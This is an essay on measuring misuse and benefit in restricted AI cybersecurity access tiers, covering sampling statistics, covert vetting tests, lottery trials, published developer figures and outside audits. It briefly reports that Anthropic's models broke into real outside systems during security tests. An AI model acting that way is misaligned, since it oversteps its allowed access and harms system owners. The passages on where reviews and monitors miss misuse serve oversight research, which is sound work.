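Suppose members run 100,000 sessions in a month. Software flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm misuse in 50. That is 5 percent of flagged sessions and 0.05 percent of all sessions, but neither figure is the misuse rate, because nobody has reviewed the other 99,000. Both figures would also change if the developer made the software more sensitive, even if members behaved as before.

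Now suppose reviewers also read 3,000 of the unflagged sessions, picked at random, and find misuse in six. If that rate of 0.2 percent holds for all unflagged sessions, they contain about 198 cases of misuse. That brings the total to 248, of which the software caught about a fifth. Because the sample turned up only six cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent range for the total runs from about 120 to 480. Even so, the developer can now estimate both the misuse rate and how much misuse its software misses.

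Reviewing only flagged records can be enough when what reviewers are looking for leaves a definite trace. After its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic used software to scan about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The software flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. This filter was sensible because a model cannot break into an outside system without connecting to it. But an approved penetration tester who attacks the wrong company may leave no comparable sign.

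### The rule of three

Reviewers may find no misuse at all in a random sample. The true rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit. If a share p of sessions involves misuse, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions are all clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. When p is small, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the "rule of three". With 3,000 clean sessions, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high or higher would produce a clean sample of this size at most about 5 percent of the time.

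This assumes that reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they recognise only a share d, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

The next table also shows the cost, assuming half an hour per session and 1,500 working hours per reviewer a year.

| Clean sessions | Limit if reviewers recognise all misuse | Limit if they recognise half | Limit if they recognise a tenth | Reviewers needed for a year |
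|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

Training reviewers to recognise more misuse can therefore help as much as reading more sessions. To estimate d, the developer can write realistic examples of misuse, mix them into the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Real offenders may be subtler than the staff who write the examples, so this test will probably overestimate d. A developer that uses an AI model as a cheaper reviewer should test the model the same way.

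The limit applies to sessions rather than members. One member could be responsible for all the misuse, or a hundred members could each have misused the tier once. To learn how many members misuse it, the developer would have to pick members at random and review all or a large share of their sessions.

### What a clean sample can miss

If members run a million sessions a year, a misuse rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 1,000 misused sessions. If one session helped someone cause a catastrophe, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Reviewers would have to read every session to be sure of finding it, and by then the member would already have the answer.

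Even very large samples have this limit. In a June 2026 study, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to try to predict how its models would behave after release. The method could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026). For capabilities that could cause mass harm, a developer has to rely on checking requests before the model answers, and a clean sample does not justify relaxing those checks.

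A bigger sample also does not help when misuse looks like ordinary work in the log, as an illegal break-in by a penetration tester can. For this kind of misuse, d could be close to zero even if reviewers catch most other kinds. The developer has to look outside the log, for example by picking 100 approved projects at random and asking the owner of each target whether it gave permission. If all 100 confirm, the share of unauthorised projects is probably below 3 percent. This check would not expose a member who finds a flaw during an authorised test and later sells it.

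### Covert applications

A developer can test its vetting with invented applications, as GAO did when it tested the licensing of radioactive materials. A senior executive or an outside auditor authorises the test, and the reviewers do not know about it. One applicant might be a company that exists only on paper. Another might be a real security professional, working with the testers, whose supposed client does not exist. Some should be honest applicants with unusual paperwork, to check whether reviewers wrongly reject them.

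The testers need legal advice and the consent of anyone whose identity they use, and they should not forge government documents. Approval should lead to an empty account, so that the test never releases a dangerous capability. The developer records which check stopped each application, or which checks it passed.

The rule of three applies here as well. If 30 similar false applications all fail, the chance that another would succeed is probably below about 10 percent. That is a much weaker result than 30 straight refusals might suggest, and the estimate covers only the kinds of deception the testers tried.

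The same method works after a member is admitted. With the member's agreement, a tester could log in as somebody who is not on the approved list, or ask for help with a target outside the project. That target would be a practice system that the testers own. The developer then measures how long someone takes to respond.

### Measuring the benefit to defenders

A tier with no misuse may still be of little use. To measure its benefit, a developer needs to know what members would have achieved without access, which members' own before-and-after figures cannot show. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, patched 271 flaws after scanning one version with Mythos Preview. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that this was more than ten times the number found in a comparable scan of an earlier version with the older model Claude Opus 4.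 The difference is large enough that Mythos Preview very likely helped. But the code had changed between the scans, and Mozilla might have found many of the same flaws with a publicly available model newer than Claude Opus 4.

Drawing lots for early admission would give a fairer answer, as it would in customs. The developer could group qualified applicants by size and type, then draw lots within each group to decide who is admitted now and who in six months. Those who wait would keep using the public models, so the comparison would measure what the tier adds beyond those models.

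Anthropic has already admitted members in stages (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but those stages cannot replace a random draw, because Anthropic chose the first group for the importance of its software. OpenAI may have a better opportunity. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks, and aimed for them to use the subsidised access within six months. If OpenAI could not help all of them at once, it could have drawn lots to decide the order.

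Drawing lots for access would make some defenders wait while attackers do not. That is a good reason to exempt any organisation that is under attack or protects something vital, and to draw lots only where applicants already have to wait because reviewers have limited time.

The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as how the developer picks the groups. People care most about break-ins, but these are too rare for a small trial. If 5 percent of organisations suffered a serious break-in over six months and access halved that, the developer would need about 900 organisations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A more practical measure is how long an organisation takes to repair a serious flaw, because nearly every organisation has flaws to repair. The comparison would still miss part of the benefit, since a member that fixes widely used software also protects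 the organisations waiting for access.

If access can't be assigned by lottery, the developer can compare members with later applicants of similar size, industry and past repair speed. Some selection bias would remain, because companies that apply early may have better security teams.

### What developers had published by late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about what their tiers allow than about what members do with them. Both tested how their models respond to offensive security work at different levels of access:

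| Access | OpenAI: advanced requests completed | Anthropic: tasks blocked by safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.5% | 50 of 50 |
| Daybreak Blue or Defense Access | 2.0% | 46 of 50 |
| Daybreak Red or Red Team Access | 95.0% | None of 50 |

The OpenAI figures come from *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) and compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red. The Anthropic figures, for Claude Opus 5.5, come from *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). The two tests differ, so the columns cannot show which company is stricter. In both tests, nearly all the extra offensive help comes with the higher tier, so a developer with limited staff should concentrate its random reviews and covert applications on that tier.

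OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives a September total of "2,000 approved organizations and workspaces". An organisation can have several workspaces, so there may be fewer than 2,000 organisations. The announcement gives no figures for refusals, suspensions or misuse.

Anthropic has published the most about benefits. It reported that Project Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But partners that found many flaws may have been more likely to respond, in which case scaling up their results would exaggerate the total.

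Far fewer repairs are on public record. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. He found that Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had been fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, his count of fixes had risen to 217 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). That count must miss some fixes, since Mozilla alone patched 271 flaws. Members often repair their own software without recording the fix in a public ledger, so neither the 129,000 nor the 217 measures how much safer anyone has become.

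In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release the details behind its earlier figures "a big problem". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Most information on misuse consists of examples. In September Anthropic published case studies, listed on its *Security* page, of malicious operations it had disrupted over eight months. Case studies help other developers recognise an attack but cannot show how common attacks are. No developer appears to have published a misuse rate for the members of a restricted tier.

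### Outside access to the records

No independent evaluation of a whole access tier seems to exist either, though outsiders have examined parts of the problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which were expected to evaluate its abilities and safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK. These institutes can test how a model responds to dangerous requests, but they need the developer's records to learn who gets access and what they do with it.

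A developer's report is a weaker basis for judgement than the underlying records. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. They describe their October review, done for the evaluation group METR, as relatively lightweight. It concerned the behaviour of Anthropic's own models, not misuse by customers, but outsiders who judged an access tier from a company's summary would be similarly limited, because they could question the company's reasoning but could not check the sessions behind it.

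Preparing records for an outsider can also reveal errors. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found the set of records that its first search for break-ins had missed.

An auditor's terms of access determine how much the public learns. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. An auditor of an access tier should have at least that right. The developer could remove members' names and detection methods, but should not be able to block the auditor's conclusion.

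OpenAI began a wider arrangement in November, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI could also ask them to review Daybreak's admission records and a random sample of members' sessions.

Members have reason to worry about reviewers reading their sessions, since nearly every session in a random sample will belong to an honest person. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. That trade is fair if members know about random reviews before they join. The developer can also hide names from reviewers until they find a problem, and let outside auditors read sessions only on its own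 premises. If a tier is very small, the developer should publish figures less often or combine them with another tier's, since reporting even one suspension could identify the member.

Customers who want no data kept are harder to include in a random review of sessions. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring can catch misuse as it happens, but nobody can later draw a random sample from sessions that weren't kept. The developer could ask these customers to let it select a few sessions at random as they take place, review them, and then delete them. If a customer refuses, the developer should report that customer's use separately as unreviewed and exclude it from any claim about how rare misuse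 is.
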